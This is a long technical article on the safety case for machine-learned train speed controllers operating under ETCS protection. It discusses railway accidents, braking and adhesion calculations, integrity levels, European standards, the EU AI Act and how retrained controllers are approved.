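Engineers on the German research project AutomatedTrain had to restrict the task considerably to make this acceptable. In September 2026, as Claij reported, the project's partners demonstrated a converted Siemens Mireo train that prepared itself for service and ran without a driver or passengers from the depot to its starting station. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) called it the train's first fully automated run on an open rail system. Claij also mentions an earlier, similar trial in 2023, in which the manufacturer CAF and the Dutch operator NS had a train without passengers drive itself a few kilometres to Groningen station.

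Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) describes a design in which an empty train runs at no more than 40 km/h under full ETCS supervision, on a route with no level crossings or neutral sections. At 40 km/h the train can stop in about 100 metres with ordinary service braking. Because the train is empty, stopping in the wrong place mostly causes inconvenience.

A new central unit takes over some of the driver's tasks. When the sensors detect an object on the track, it calculates the braking distance and chooses between the horn, the service brake and the emergency brake. It sends service braking through ATO, but it commands the emergency brake directly through the vehicle's own control system, bypassing ATO and ETCS, so a fault in ATO can't block the emergency stop. According to the project, the direct command also shortens the reaction time and makes approval easier.

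The designers avoided machine learning wherever safety was involved. The system reacts the same way to any object it detects on the track, without trying to classify it. Siemens's safety platform, AVVO, monitors the train's movement and, according to Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, brings the train to a safe state after any malfunction. This would probably catch a speed controller that crashed or sent invalid commands. It is less clear whether AVVO would treat rough driving as a malfunction if the network's commands were valid.

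After an automatic stop, the train reports its position, what it detected and what it did, then waits for the control centre to decide what happens next. The project left out automatic restarting because a person can currently assess the situation more quickly and reliably than the equipment can. Leaving it out also prevents the loop of repeated stops. The fallback is a person, as at GoA2, but one who works in the control centre and can't look out of the front window or use the brake lever.

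That may be enough for an empty train near a depot, but if a train stopped in a tunnel with 600 passengers on board, the control centre would need a way to get it moving. Siemens Mobility and eleven partners are developing remote driving for such cases, but they don't plan to test it on vehicles until 2028.

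## When the protection system itself is wrong or switched off

The controller failures described so far do limited harm because the protection system keeps working. It has the right stopping point, it sends the brake command in time, and the brakes respond. Any of these can fail, and a safety filter seldom helps when one does, because its calculations normally use data from ETCS.

| What goes wrong | What the protection system does | Example |
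|---|---|---|
| Brakes weaker than assumed | Commands the brakes in time, but the train overruns | Talerddig, Wales, 2024 |
| Wrong speed or position | Compares the wrong figures and may brake too late | Sliding wheels |
| Missing or wrong track data | Enforces the wrong limit | Cambrian line, Wales, 2017 |
| Undetected train | Lets the next train run into it | Fort Totten, Washington, 2009; Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017 |
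| Software error | Lets two trains onto conflicting routes | Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, 2019 |
| Protection reduced or bypassed | Enforces a low speed, or nothing | Metrorail's manual mode without protection |

None of these events involved a learned controller, but for each one we can ask whether the driving made the outcome better or worse.

### Rails too slippery for the brakes

The example train in the braking calculation had a safe deceleration of 0.77 m/s² on a 10‰ downhill slope, so ETCS allowed it 1,283 metres to stop from 160 km/h once the brakes were on. If slippery rails cut the deceleration to 0.4 m/s², the train needs 44.44²/(2 × 0.4), or about 2,469 metres, even though ETCS sends the right command on time and the brakes stay on throughout. The train is still travelling at 111 km/h when it passes the point where it should have stopped, and it comes to rest 1,186 metres further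 on.

A controller that never goes near the ETCS limit can also overrun its target when the rails are slippery. Suppose it plans to brake at 0.6 m/s² and starts 1,646 metres before the target. If the rails allow only 0.4 m/s², the train passes the target at 92 km/h and stops 823 metres beyond it. ETCS would intervene on the way, but the emergency brake acts through the same wheels and is limited by the same grip.

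British railways sort adhesion into four levels. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reproduces them from an industry manual. The last column multiplies the coefficient of friction by 9.81 to give the highest braking rate possible on level track.

| Level | Typical conditions | Coefficient of friction | Strongest braking |
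|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean rails, wet or dry | Above 0.15 | Above 1.5 m/s² |
| Medium | Damp rails with some contamination | 0.10–0.15 | 1.0–1.5 m/s² |
| Low | Typical autumn mornings, with dew and light rust | 0.05–0.09 | 0.5–0.9 m/s² |
| Exceptionally low | Severe contamination, often from leaves | Below 0.05 | Below 0.5 m/s² |

The train in the worked example needs an adhesion coefficient of about 0.05 to slow at 0.4 m/s² on its downhill slope, which is at the bottom of the "low" range. RAIB doesn't say how often adhesion falls that far, but it regards coefficients down to 0.05 as normal conditions that trains should be able to handle by dropping sand. Such conditions are far more likely than the one-in-a-billion braking shortfall allowed for by the confidence level for dry rails. The wet-rail factor, Kwet, covers only rails no more slippery than those in the reference tests.

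RAIB also cites a 2010 incident in which a train ran 4 km past its station at Stonegate, almost certainly with empty sand hoppers. After another low-adhesion accident, at Salisbury in 2021, Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, commissioned research with other bodies into low adhesion, according to the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2025).

### The collision at Talerddig

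On the evening of 21 October 2024, a two-car train on the Cambrian lines in Wales was due to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig and wait for a train coming the other way. A driver was operating it under ETCS supervision. About 640 metres before the stopping point, the train was travelling at 91 km/h, too fast for the 50 km/h limit at the loop entrance, so ETCS applied the full service brake. Six seconds later it commanded the emergency brake, which is no stronger than the full service brake on this type of train.

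At that moment the train was doing 80 km/h with about 500 metres left. Full braking on good rails gives 0.88 m/s², which would have stopped it in 280 metres. In the loop it slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s². It passed the stopping point at 54 km/h, left the loop and started down a slope of 1 in 56, where gravity cancelled the little braking that remained. It hit the other train at 39 km/h, 1,080 metres past the stopping point. One passenger died, and four people were seriously injured.

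RAIB estimated the friction coefficient at 0.06 on the approach, which was not unusual there in October, and 0.035 on the slope. In simulations, a working automatic sander delivering sand at the maximum rate would have stopped the train in time. The sander had probably failed because of an electrical fault. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button, and sand came out, but the button's circuit bypassed the faulty parts.

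The signalling designers had assumed normal adhesion. Network Rail's braking document for the project said that allowing for every level of adhesion would make the system too conservative, and left it to drivers to adapt when rails were very slippery. Yet the overrun assessment quoted a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance, and in effect ruled out an overrun past the safety margin, which extended 81 metres beyond the stopping point instead of the usual 180. This is close to the mistake ERA warns about, of treating a target for sending brake commands as a guarantee about stopping.

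Continuous light braking could have changed the outcome. The driver had braked lightly twice and released the brakes each time, so the train coasted for about five and a half seconds before the final braking. RAIB simulated the same approach with light braking throughout and no sand. The simulated train entered the loop at 58 km/h instead of about 70 and stopped around 30 metres past the mark, within the 81-metre margin.

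This should worry anyone training a controller to save energy, because the classical solution is to coast and then brake firmly. If every simulated run has good rails, the reward doesn't penalise late braking. Letting the controller ignore the permitted-speed curve makes the potential overrun longer. At 160 km/h, the example train's EBI limit is about 180 metres closer to the target than the limit a driver has to obey, so a controller that waits until the EBI limit to brake overruns by that much more on slippery rails.

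A controller could also have done better than the driver. On this approach, the warnings for one speed limit could mask the first warnings for the next, and the driver probably got a late prompt about the 50 km/h limit. ATO gets the limits from the data link, so it doesn't depend on the prompts. It could also plan for gentle braking wherever the railway reports poor adhesion. ETCS can cap the deceleration it assumes on slippery rails, but only if someone knows they are slippery. The forecast for Talerddig that evening was "poor adhesion", though no driver had reported anything abnormal there that day. A shower had dampened the rails about 15 minutes before the train arrived.

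Frequent interventions had also gone largely unnoticed. The other train's ETCS recorder showed 17 service brake interventions in the 21 days before the accident. Each intervention demands full braking, which is hardest to achieve on slippery rails. The operator lacked the software to read these recorders and had to guess at interventions from patterns in other data. A railway that wants to count how often the protection system overrides a learned controller first needs to be able to read the recorders.

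### Sliding wheels and wrong speeds

When braking force exceeds the available grip, the wheels slide, turning more slowly than the train is moving. Wheel-slide protection limits the sliding. RAIB explains that it typically still lets a wheel turn about 15% slower than the train's speed, because some sliding cleans the rail and can improve the grip for the wheels behind.

A sensor that counts wheel turns then reads 85 km/h when the train is travelling at 100 km/h. A computer using that reading calculates a stopping distance 28% too short. At a deceleration of 0.77 m/s², it calculates 362 metres when the train needs 501.

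The calculated position drifts too. Over a kilometre of continuous sliding, the wheel measures only 850 metres, so the train is 150 metres further along than calculated. The standard ETCS allowance for error over that distance is 55 metres. Designers therefore add other sensors. The ETCS equipment on the Cambrian lines also uses Doppler radar to measure speed over the ground, and each balise the train passes corrects the position.

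If a bad reading gets through, ATO receives it as well. Suppose the train is travelling at 100 km/h with 500 metres left, so it has to brake at 0.77 m/s². A controller that receives a reading of 85 km/h calculates that 0.56 m/s² is enough and brakes less hard. Braking earlier and more gently reduces the sliding, so the controller has some influence over how accurate its own measurements are.

### Trains that disappeared from the signalling

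The Washington Metro detects trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, which marks the section as occupied. The protection system sends speed commands through the rails to each train, based on which sections ahead are occupied. A train that receives no command has to stop.

On 22 June 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station was picking up a stray signal from its own electronics that looked like the signal it normally received when the track was empty. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports that a train moving slowly behind another entered this section of track, lost its speed commands and stopped. Stopping was the fail-safe response, but it left the train where the system could not detect it.

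The next train, under automatic control, had also stopped. After 39 seconds its speed command rose from zero to 55 mph (89 km/h), and it accelerated. About 48 seconds later it hit the stationary train, killing its operator and eight other people. She had pressed the emergency brake, but there was not enough time to stop once the other train came into full view, according to a copy of the board's findings in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*.

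The circuit had been faulty for five days. Other trains had presumably rolled through it before they could stop. Operators were used to brief losses of speed commands and reported nothing. The alarms didn't help either, because the system produced about 5,000 false "occupied" and 3,000 false "vacant" alarms a week, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track*.

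Metro had already had two near-collisions with a similar cause, at Rosslyn in 2005. Engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the board interviewed knew about it. A 1980 study of how trains might collide had left out failures in the train control system.

No controller that relied on the speed commands could have prevented the collision. A gentler one might have made it less severe, since a train at 45 mph has a third less kinetic energy than one at 55 mph. A controller making up lost time would have made it worse.

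Singapore had a comparable accident at Joo Koon station on 15 November 2017, while the line was changing to new signalling. The Land Transport Authority explained that a train had lost a protective software feature when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. The system then treated the six-car train as a three-car one. A second train stopped 36 metres behind it, then moved forward and hit it, injuring more than 30 people.

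If the cars are about 23 metres long and the missing three were at the back, the system's calculation used about 105 metres of clear track when there were only 36. The controller could affect only how hard the train accelerated. Over a fixed distance, the energy a train gains is proportional to its acceleration. At 0.3 m/s² it would reach 17 km/h in 36 metres, and at 0.8 m/s² it would reach 27 km/h with more than two and a half times the energy.

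A layer of crushed leaves can weaken braking, and it can also insulate a train's wheels from the rails so that the train goes undetected. ORR (2024) describes a Network Rail standard that covers sites at high risk of both low adhesion and undetected trains in the leaf-fall season, and a draft revision that assesses the two risks separately. At such a site, the same leaves could hide one train and lengthen the stopping distance of the next.

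### Data lost in a restart

An earlier failure on the Cambrian lines did not involve slippery rails. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line while the signalling system was not sending them temporary speed restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The restriction was there to give people enough time to cross. Someone who first sees a train 250 metres away has 30 seconds before it arrives at 30 km/h, but only 11 seconds at 80 km/h.

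The signalling computer had restarted the evening before and had not reloaded the restrictions. The designers had relied on signallers to check the upload independently, but the screen for this check wrongly showed that the restrictions had been loaded. A driver revealed the failure when he reported faulty information on his cab display.

A speed controller would probably have done worse than that driver. ETCS on each train was correctly enforcing the limits it had received, so ATO would have run at 80 km/h every time and reported nothing. ATO could have helped only if its own track data had contained the restriction from a separate source, because it would then have kept to the lower limit.

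One of RAIB's recommendations, quoted in ORR (2024), was that Network Rail learn more from such failures by documenting and categorising safety-critical ETCS failures and keeping the data needed to investigate them. RAIB has begun a preliminary examination of an ETCS failure on 15 September 2026 near Welshpool, also on the Cambrian lines. It classes this as a wrong-side failure, meaning one that leaves trains with less protection than they should have.

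Engineers were testing new signalling on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line on the night of 18 March 2019, with no passengers on board. The system had a main computer and two backups, and data went missing when the second backup took over. Two trains then entered a crossover near Central station from different directions and collided. Both drivers went to hospital.

Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department traced the collision of two trains during a test to a programming error in the protection system. The system's second backup lacked the data needed to keep two trains from using the crossover at once, and the supplier did not find the error in its checks before the test. Both trains had permission to proceed, so a learned speed controller that followed the system's permission would still have collided. Taking the crossover at a cautious speed would have reduced the damage, and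 a driver watching the track ahead might have reduced it too.

At Joo Koon, on the Cambrian line and in Hong Kong, protection was lost during a change of state. Tests that start with everything loaded and running can easily miss such a fault. Tests of a learned controller with the protection system should therefore include restarts, switches to backup computers and boundaries between old and new signalling.

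### One error that misleads both systems

Suppose, with invented figures, that the controller fails to brake on one approach in 10,000 and the protection system fails on one in a million. If the failures are independent, both occur on the same approach once in ten billion approaches. But suppose both systems take their position from the same source, and on one approach in a million that position is wrong by enough that neither brakes in time. The train then overruns about once in a million approaches, 10,000 times as often, even if both computers work perfectly.

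| Event | What was wrong | Could ATO have detected it from protection-system data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten | Track shown as vacant | No |
| Joo Koon | Length of the train ahead | No |
| Cambrian line | Speed restrictions missing | No |
| Tsuen Wan line | Conflicting routes allowed | No |
| Talerddig | Grip lower than assumed | Partly, from how the train slowed under light braking |

A better controller doesn't change the first four answers. Neither does a proof about the envelope, because the proof assumes that the end of the movement authority is in the right place. A better controller could even make a shared error harder to notice, because it would drive smoothly towards the wrong point.

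The remedy is information from outside the protection system. Satellite positioning could reveal a large position error, and a forward-looking sensor could detect a stopped train that the signalling had lost track of. The sensor's range must exceed the train's stopping distance. From 55 mph, a train needs 233 metres to stop at 1.3 m/s², the most that British trains manage, and about 500 metres at the ordinary service rate of 0.6 m/s², plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. The sensor's brake command should also bypass the speed controller, as it does in AutomatedTrain.

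Independent information also brings false alarms and disagreements. If a satellite receiver and ETCS give positions 80 metres apart, the train can safely slow down as if it were at the position closer to the danger point. Every false alarm then causes some delay, but there is no need to determine which position is right.

### Driving with protection reduced or off

Railways sometimes have to move trains when the protection isn't fully working. In Washington, a train without speed commands can proceed in manual mode with permission from the control centre, and the train control system limits it to 14 mph (23 km/h). Braking at 0.6 m/s², it can stop from that speed in about 33 metres, so an attentive operator can drive on sight. Another mode turns the protection off completely. The NTSB describes it as a last resort for when faulty equipment makes the other modes impossible.

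A learned controller should not drive the train in either mode, and hardware should enforce the European rule that ATO drives only under ETCS protection. If a technician isolates ETCS while the controller and its filter keep running on the last values they received, ETCS no longer enforces the safety envelope, and the controller and filter lack the current data they need to stay inside it. The switch that isolates ETCS should therefore also disconnect ATO from the traction and brakes.

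Partial protection is harder to handle because the train may look normal. At Talerddig, after the first train overran, the other train's authority stayed in force because ETCS on the Cambrian system had no function to withdraw it automatically. That authority ended short of where the first train was by then. The signaller could have sent an emergency stop but understood from the radio call that the first train was stopping. RAIB concluded that halting the second train would not have prevented the collision but would have reduced its energy. The second train's driver saw headlights and braked, whereas an automatic controller would have kept driving towards the end of its authority.

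### Washington's return to automatic driving

After the Fort Totten collision, Metro had its operators drive every train by hand, while the protection system still enforced the speed commands. Those commands came from the same track circuits, so manual driving didn't fix train detection. An operator controlling acceleration might notice something wrong ahead, but the operator of the striking train had also been watching the track.

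To repair the signalling, engineers began reviewing reports of lost train detection twice a day, and Metro started work on real-time alerts. Metro also considered automatically cutting off speed commands wherever the system lost detection of a train, which would have made the failure delay trains instead of endangering them.

Metro kept automatic driving off for about fifteen years. Its chief executive, Randy Clarke, told the Associated Press that the crash had "paralyzed" Metro's plans for many years, Fortune reports. The platform overruns since automatic driving returned in 2024 and 2025 have been failures of stopping accuracy, not of train detection.

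By October 2026, officials had advanced a plan that could let computers fully control trains on the Red Line, where the collision happened. The plan would take years to carry out and still faces financial and technical hurdles. No operator would be on board to see a stopped train that the signalling had missed, so the case for the plan depends more on train detection than on the driving software.

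## How the safety case is built and where it is weak

Before a learned controller can carry passengers, its supplier has to show that the failures described so far are rare enough to accept. The supplier does this in a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence. An assessor who had no part in the design reads it and looks for gaps. For a learned speed controller under ETCS, the argument runs as follows:

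1. The main danger from bad driving is that the train goes too far or too fast.
2. ETCS prevents this whatever the controller commands, so ETCS carries the safety target.
3. The controller therefore has no safety function, and its software needs only Basic Integrity, the lowest level in the European standards.
4. At that level nobody has to prove how the controller behaves, so a trained network is acceptable.

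Flammini, De Donato and colleagues (2022), in *A Vision of Intelligent Train Control*, describe the same division as a "doer" and a "checker", an idea they take from work on automated road vehicles. ATO is the doer and can have a low integrity level, while ATP is the checker and needs a high one. They suggest fixed safety boundaries because deep learning is hard to certify directly. The ERTMS Users Group divides the work in much the same way, with ATO optimising the run for energy efficiency inside what the group calls the "ETCS safe envelope".

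### Integrity levels and hazard rates

European railway engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how often it may fail dangerously. Each level covers a tenfold range of tolerable hazard rates.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Basic Integrity | Above 10⁻⁵, or no safety function |

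Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware, which fails at random, but not for design mistakes in software. For software, a higher level means stricter methods of design, testing and review, which are listed in EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. According to the standard's introduction, there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software contains no faults.

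The target for the on-board ETCS equipment is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which puts it in SIL 4. At that rate, a train that runs 5,000 hours a year would have one such failure every 200,000 years on average, and a fleet of 10,000 such trains would have one every 20 years.

ERA stresses that this target covers only the command to brake, not the brakes themselves. Even if a controller drove into the limit on every approach, equipment that met the target would fail to send the command no more than once in 200,000 years per train. The argument is strongest here because the calculation does not depend on the controller.

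### How often the brakes have to work

The guarantee for the brakes is a probability per braking, not per hour, so the expected number of shortfalls grows with the number of interventions. Suppose the emergency brake falls below its guaranteed deceleration in one braking out of a billion. A train with one intervention a year then has 10⁻⁹ expected shortfalls a year. A train with identical brakes and ETCS equipment but ten interventions a day has 3,650 times as many.

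| Accepted shortfalls | One intervention a year | Ten interventions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ brakings | One in a billion years | One in 274,000 years |
| 1 in 10⁸ brakings | One in 100 million years | One in 27,400 years |

ERA uses both confidence levels in its worked examples, 10⁻⁹ for the high-speed train and 10⁻⁸ for the three-coach train. At one intervention a year, brake shortfalls are negligible compared with one failed ETCS command in 200,000 years. At ten interventions a day, they are nearly as frequent as failed commands at 10⁻⁹ and seven times as frequent at 10⁻⁸. The braking formula has no input for how often the brakes will have to act, so someone has to assume that rate separately, and it depends on the controller.

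One intervention a year may be too low an estimate even for human drivers. The service brake interventions recorded on one of the trains in the Talerddig collision work out at nearly 300 a year. A controller that depended on its safety filter could cause far more interventions if the filter failed.

A braking shortfall does not necessarily cause a collision. On dry rails, the illustrative train from the braking calculation has a guaranteed rate of 0.97 m/s² before the effect of the slope. If its brakes deliver 1% less, it still stops from 160 km/h in about 1,140 metres on the downhill slope. ETCS allows it 1,283 metres because the calculation also includes a reduction for wet rails. On wet rails, the same 1% shortfall would take the train about 15 metres past the stopping point. Many railways leave a longer margin than that, and a collision would also require another train within reach.

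These figures therefore overstate the danger from random brake faults, but they leave out slippery rails, which weaken the brakes far more often than one time in a billion.

### Bad driving and bad brakes in the same weather

Bad driving and weak brakes may not be independent, so multiplying their probabilities can understate the risk. A learned controller may fail most often in rare weather, because its training runs contained little of it, and the brakes are also weakest in that weather.

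In this example, which uses invented figures, the rails are slippery on 1% of approaches.

| Rails | Share of approaches | Controller fails to brake | Emergency brake falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Slippery | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Averaged over all approaches, the controller fails about twice in 100,000 and the brakes fall short about once in 1,000. Multiplying these averages gives one combined failure in 50 million approaches, which understates the risk by a factor of 50. Nearly all combined failures occur on slippery rails, which affect 1% of approaches. On those approaches, the controller fails once in 1,000 and the brakes fall short once in 10, so the combined failure rate over all approaches is about one in a million (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1).

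If c and b are the two failure probabilities in given weather, the exact relation is

P(both fail) = mean(c) × mean(b) + cov(c, b)

The covariance, cov(c, b), is positive when both probabilities rise in the same weather. An engineer who leaves it out can get the wrong answer even after measuring each average perfectly.

Human drivers also make more mistakes in bad weather, but they know when it is autumn and can brake earlier. A network whose only inputs are speed, distance and time has no information about the conditions until the wheels start to slide.

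### How a supplier can respond

A safety filter that keeps the train short of the ETCS limit reduces the number of interventions. If it catches 99% of the controller's mistakes, ten interventions a day become one every ten days. In the weather example, if a filter lowers the failure rate on slippery rails from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the combined risk falls from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million. Multiplying the averages is then correct again, because the controller plus filter is no worse on slippery rails than on good ones.

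The filter has to allow for weak braking. If it assumes the usual 0.6 m/s² when the rails permit only 0.4, it lets the train get too close to the limit in the conditions where an intervention is least likely to succeed.

The railway can also limit the number of interventions, for example by withdrawing a controller after a second intervention within 30 days. A train that averages one intervention a year would trigger this rule in only about 0.3% of 30-day periods, while a train that averages ten a day would trigger it on the first day. A controller that stayed in service could have no more than about 12 interventions a year. Without the rule, a controller with ten a day would have 3,650.

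Such a rule would fit into the safety case as an application condition, something the railway has to do for the argument to hold. Erskine and Milburn (2019) explain in *Digital Train Control* that when the technology can't meet a condition, railways usually make it a task for people in the rule book. On a train without a driver, the equipment or the control centre has to do these tasks. Automatic counting is therefore safer than relying on someone to notice.

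Separate sensing can break the link between the two failures if the controller receives information about poor adhesion before it needs to brake hard. The ERTMS Users Group requires ATO to use adhesion information from the trackside system and to report any change it detects during the journey. If conditions require a new plan, the trackside system sends revised journey profiles to every ATO train in the area. A report from a sliding train can therefore reach the trains behind it, but the first train to arrive after a shower gets no warning. The railway could protect that train with a fixed rule, such as braking gently at known leaf-fall sites all autumn.

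### What testing can add

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). If r is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

The table applies this rule to a test fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year.

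| Claim | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour | 3 billion | 6,000 years |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour | 300,000 | 7 months |
| Fewer than one intervention per train per year | 15,000 | 11 days |

Testing can't show that ETCS meets its target, so SIL 4 equipment also needs rigorous design and analysis. In less than two weeks, however, a railway can establish by testing how often a controller triggers interventions, the figure missing from the basic argument. A single intervention doesn't invalidate the test, but it raises the upper limit on the intervention rate to about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs roughly 24,000 hours instead of 15,000.

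The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If rails are slippery 1% of the time, only 150 of the 15,000 hours are on slippery rails. With no interventions in those 150 hours, the railway could claim only that the intervention rate on slippery rails is below one in 50 hours. Showing that this rate is as low as the overall rate would take 1.5 million hours of ordinary service, or three years for the 100 trains. Testing on deliberately slippery track or in simulation can shorten this, but simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulated wheels slide like real ones.

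Erskine and Milburn expect learned systems to gain acceptance through a "proven in use" safety case, built up over long observation. Developers would first put the system through extreme conditions in training and testing, then run it in service with a driver present. They cite research on autonomous cars suggesting that the public may accept such systems only if they are about 100 times safer than the average driver. By the same rule of 3/n, showing a failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many failure-free hours.

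### What the standards allow

Three European standards shape the safety case. Under EN 50126, engineers identify the hazards, decide how much each risk must fall, choose an architecture and give each function an integrity level. EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling electronics, including its application conditions. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, covers software on trains and in signalling. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

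EN 50716 leaves the choice of integrity level to the process in EN 50126. It says the right level depends partly on how far other systems carry out safety functions, which supports giving ATO a low level when ETCS protects the train. Its table of software design methods makes no recommendation for or against artificial intelligence and machine learning at Basic Integrity, but lists them as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to SIL 4. EN 50128 had the same ratings, but only for artificial intelligence that corrects faults.

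"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a supplier may still use the method if it documents its reasons. At Basic Integrity the supplier doesn't need this justification, but the standard still highly recommends written requirements, a validation plan and tests of the running software. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is slightly more lenient. Erskine and Milburn report that it makes no recommendation on artificial intelligence at SIL 1 and advises against it only at higher levels.

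An annex to EN 50716 explains the caution. Normally, engineers break each requirement down into smaller ones and trace them to pieces of code, so that they can check each piece. A trained network has no such pieces. The annex lists four problems that neither existing methods nor those in development can yet be trusted to solve:

- The training data may leave out situations that occur in service.
- Nobody can tell how much of the network a set of tests has covered.
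- The network may have learned a different function from the intended one.
- A small change in the input can completely change the output.

The annex treats the program that trains the network and the platform that runs it as ordinary software. Existing methods therefore apply to much of a learned controller, but not to its weights.

A draft amendment from April 2026 would change little. According to its foreword, reproduced by iTeh Standards, it gives guidance and adds no technical requirements. Members of the standards body had until 26 June to comment, and iTeh's catalogue gives April 2027 as the publication date. The planned contents listed by the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), include examples of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical. If the examples covered speed control, they would make the third and fourth steps of the argument easier to defend, but they wouldn't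 settle how often a controller may cause interventions.

Outside the railway, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) recognises the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. According to Nemko, a testing company, the report contains guidance but no mandatory requirements. The report's successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024. The guidance part also covers conventional protection around AI. Comments on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026.

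### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, if the product needs third-party assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that a product uses solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. This exclusion seems to cover an energy-saving speed controller under ETCS.

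But the next paragraph of the law again includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Neither paragraph mentions protection by other equipment. A supplier could argue that ETCS makes a failed controller harmless, but an opponent could reply that a freight controller might brake too hard over a set of points and derail the train without ETCS detecting anything wrong. The legal classification therefore depends on the same disputed question as the integrity level.

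The classification currently has limited consequences for trains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that only a few articles apply directly to products under certain sector laws, including the directive on railway interoperability. The detailed requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on risk management and training data, will apply to trains only when the European Union adds equivalents to railway law. According to the 2026 regulation, this is expected "in due course". Until then, member states may allow tests of such systems in real conditions if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission.

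### Approving a retrained controller

The maintenance rules in EN 50716 apply to every change, however small. Before starting work, the supplier decides whether the change is major or minor and submits its reasons to the validator, who checks that the software suits its intended use. For SIL 1 to SIL 4, the assessor also reviews this decision. The supplier must analyse how the change affects the whole system, including the people who use it, repeat tests as far as the integrity level requires, and be able to restore the previous release.

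An engineer who changes one rule in a conventional program can often show that other functions stay the same, and test only the affected ones. Retraining can change all 4,600 or so weights in a small network at once, so the supplier can't assume that any earlier test result still holds, and the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. The supplier can't avoid this by classifying the weights as configuration data, because EN 50716 applies the same maintenance rules to such data.

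The railway doesn't have to repeat the approval of ETCS as long as the equipment and its interface with ATO stay the same. This is a large saving that makes regular retraining affordable. But the ETCS safety case may rely on an assumed number of interventions, which the new network could exceed. At Basic Integrity, EN 50716 doesn't require the assessor to review the change. A network that raised the number from one a year to ten a day could therefore enter service based only on the supplier's own analysis. The railway can prevent this by writing the highest acceptable intervention rate into the approval and requiring every new version to pass the same test.

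A controller that keeps learning in service would change between tests. Flammini and colleagues place such controllers in the highest of their four "grades of intelligence", above those that developers train once and never update. They place conventional ATP with an adaptive ATO in the second grade. For now, the practical choice is to freeze the network in service, collect data and release a new version at intervals.

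Railway law might borrow the AI Act's more flexible rule, under which a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier could then describe its retraining procedure and acceptance tests in advance. The assessor would approve the procedure once, and new versions that passed the tests would not need a full assessment.

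### Whether the controller's internals matter

The case for ignoring the learned controller's internals starts from the proof that the envelope is safe for any sequence of permitted commands, including random ones. The ETCS target also holds for any controller. Railways already accept conventional ATO without proof that its software is free of faults, so demanding such proof for a neural network would be inconsistent. Inspecting the network might not help anyway, since an assessor can learn almost nothing from a list of weights.

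The argument against leaving the controller out of the safety assessment is that train protection makes only the command to brake independent of it. The way the controller drives still determines how often the train has to rely on that braking, in what weather, and how much harm occurs within the limits. Two neural networks running under the same ETCS equipment can differ by a factor of thousands in expected brake shortfalls, yet an assessor who never examined the controller would give both the same approval.

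Much of this disagreement disappears if the railway measures the controller's behaviour from outside. An assessor doesn't need to understand the weights to accept 15,000 hours without an intervention, or to limit the forces that a freight controller may cause between wagons. But no test fleet can collect enough hours in rare conditions, so there it is valuable to know how the controller works. An engineer can show that a written rule never brakes later when the reported adhesion falls, even for values that no train has met. Verification software may be able to prove the same for a small neural network, but the proof no longer holds after the network is retrained. A separate speed cap, calculated from the reported adhesion by a rule that engineers can read, gives the same assurance and stays valid when the network changes.
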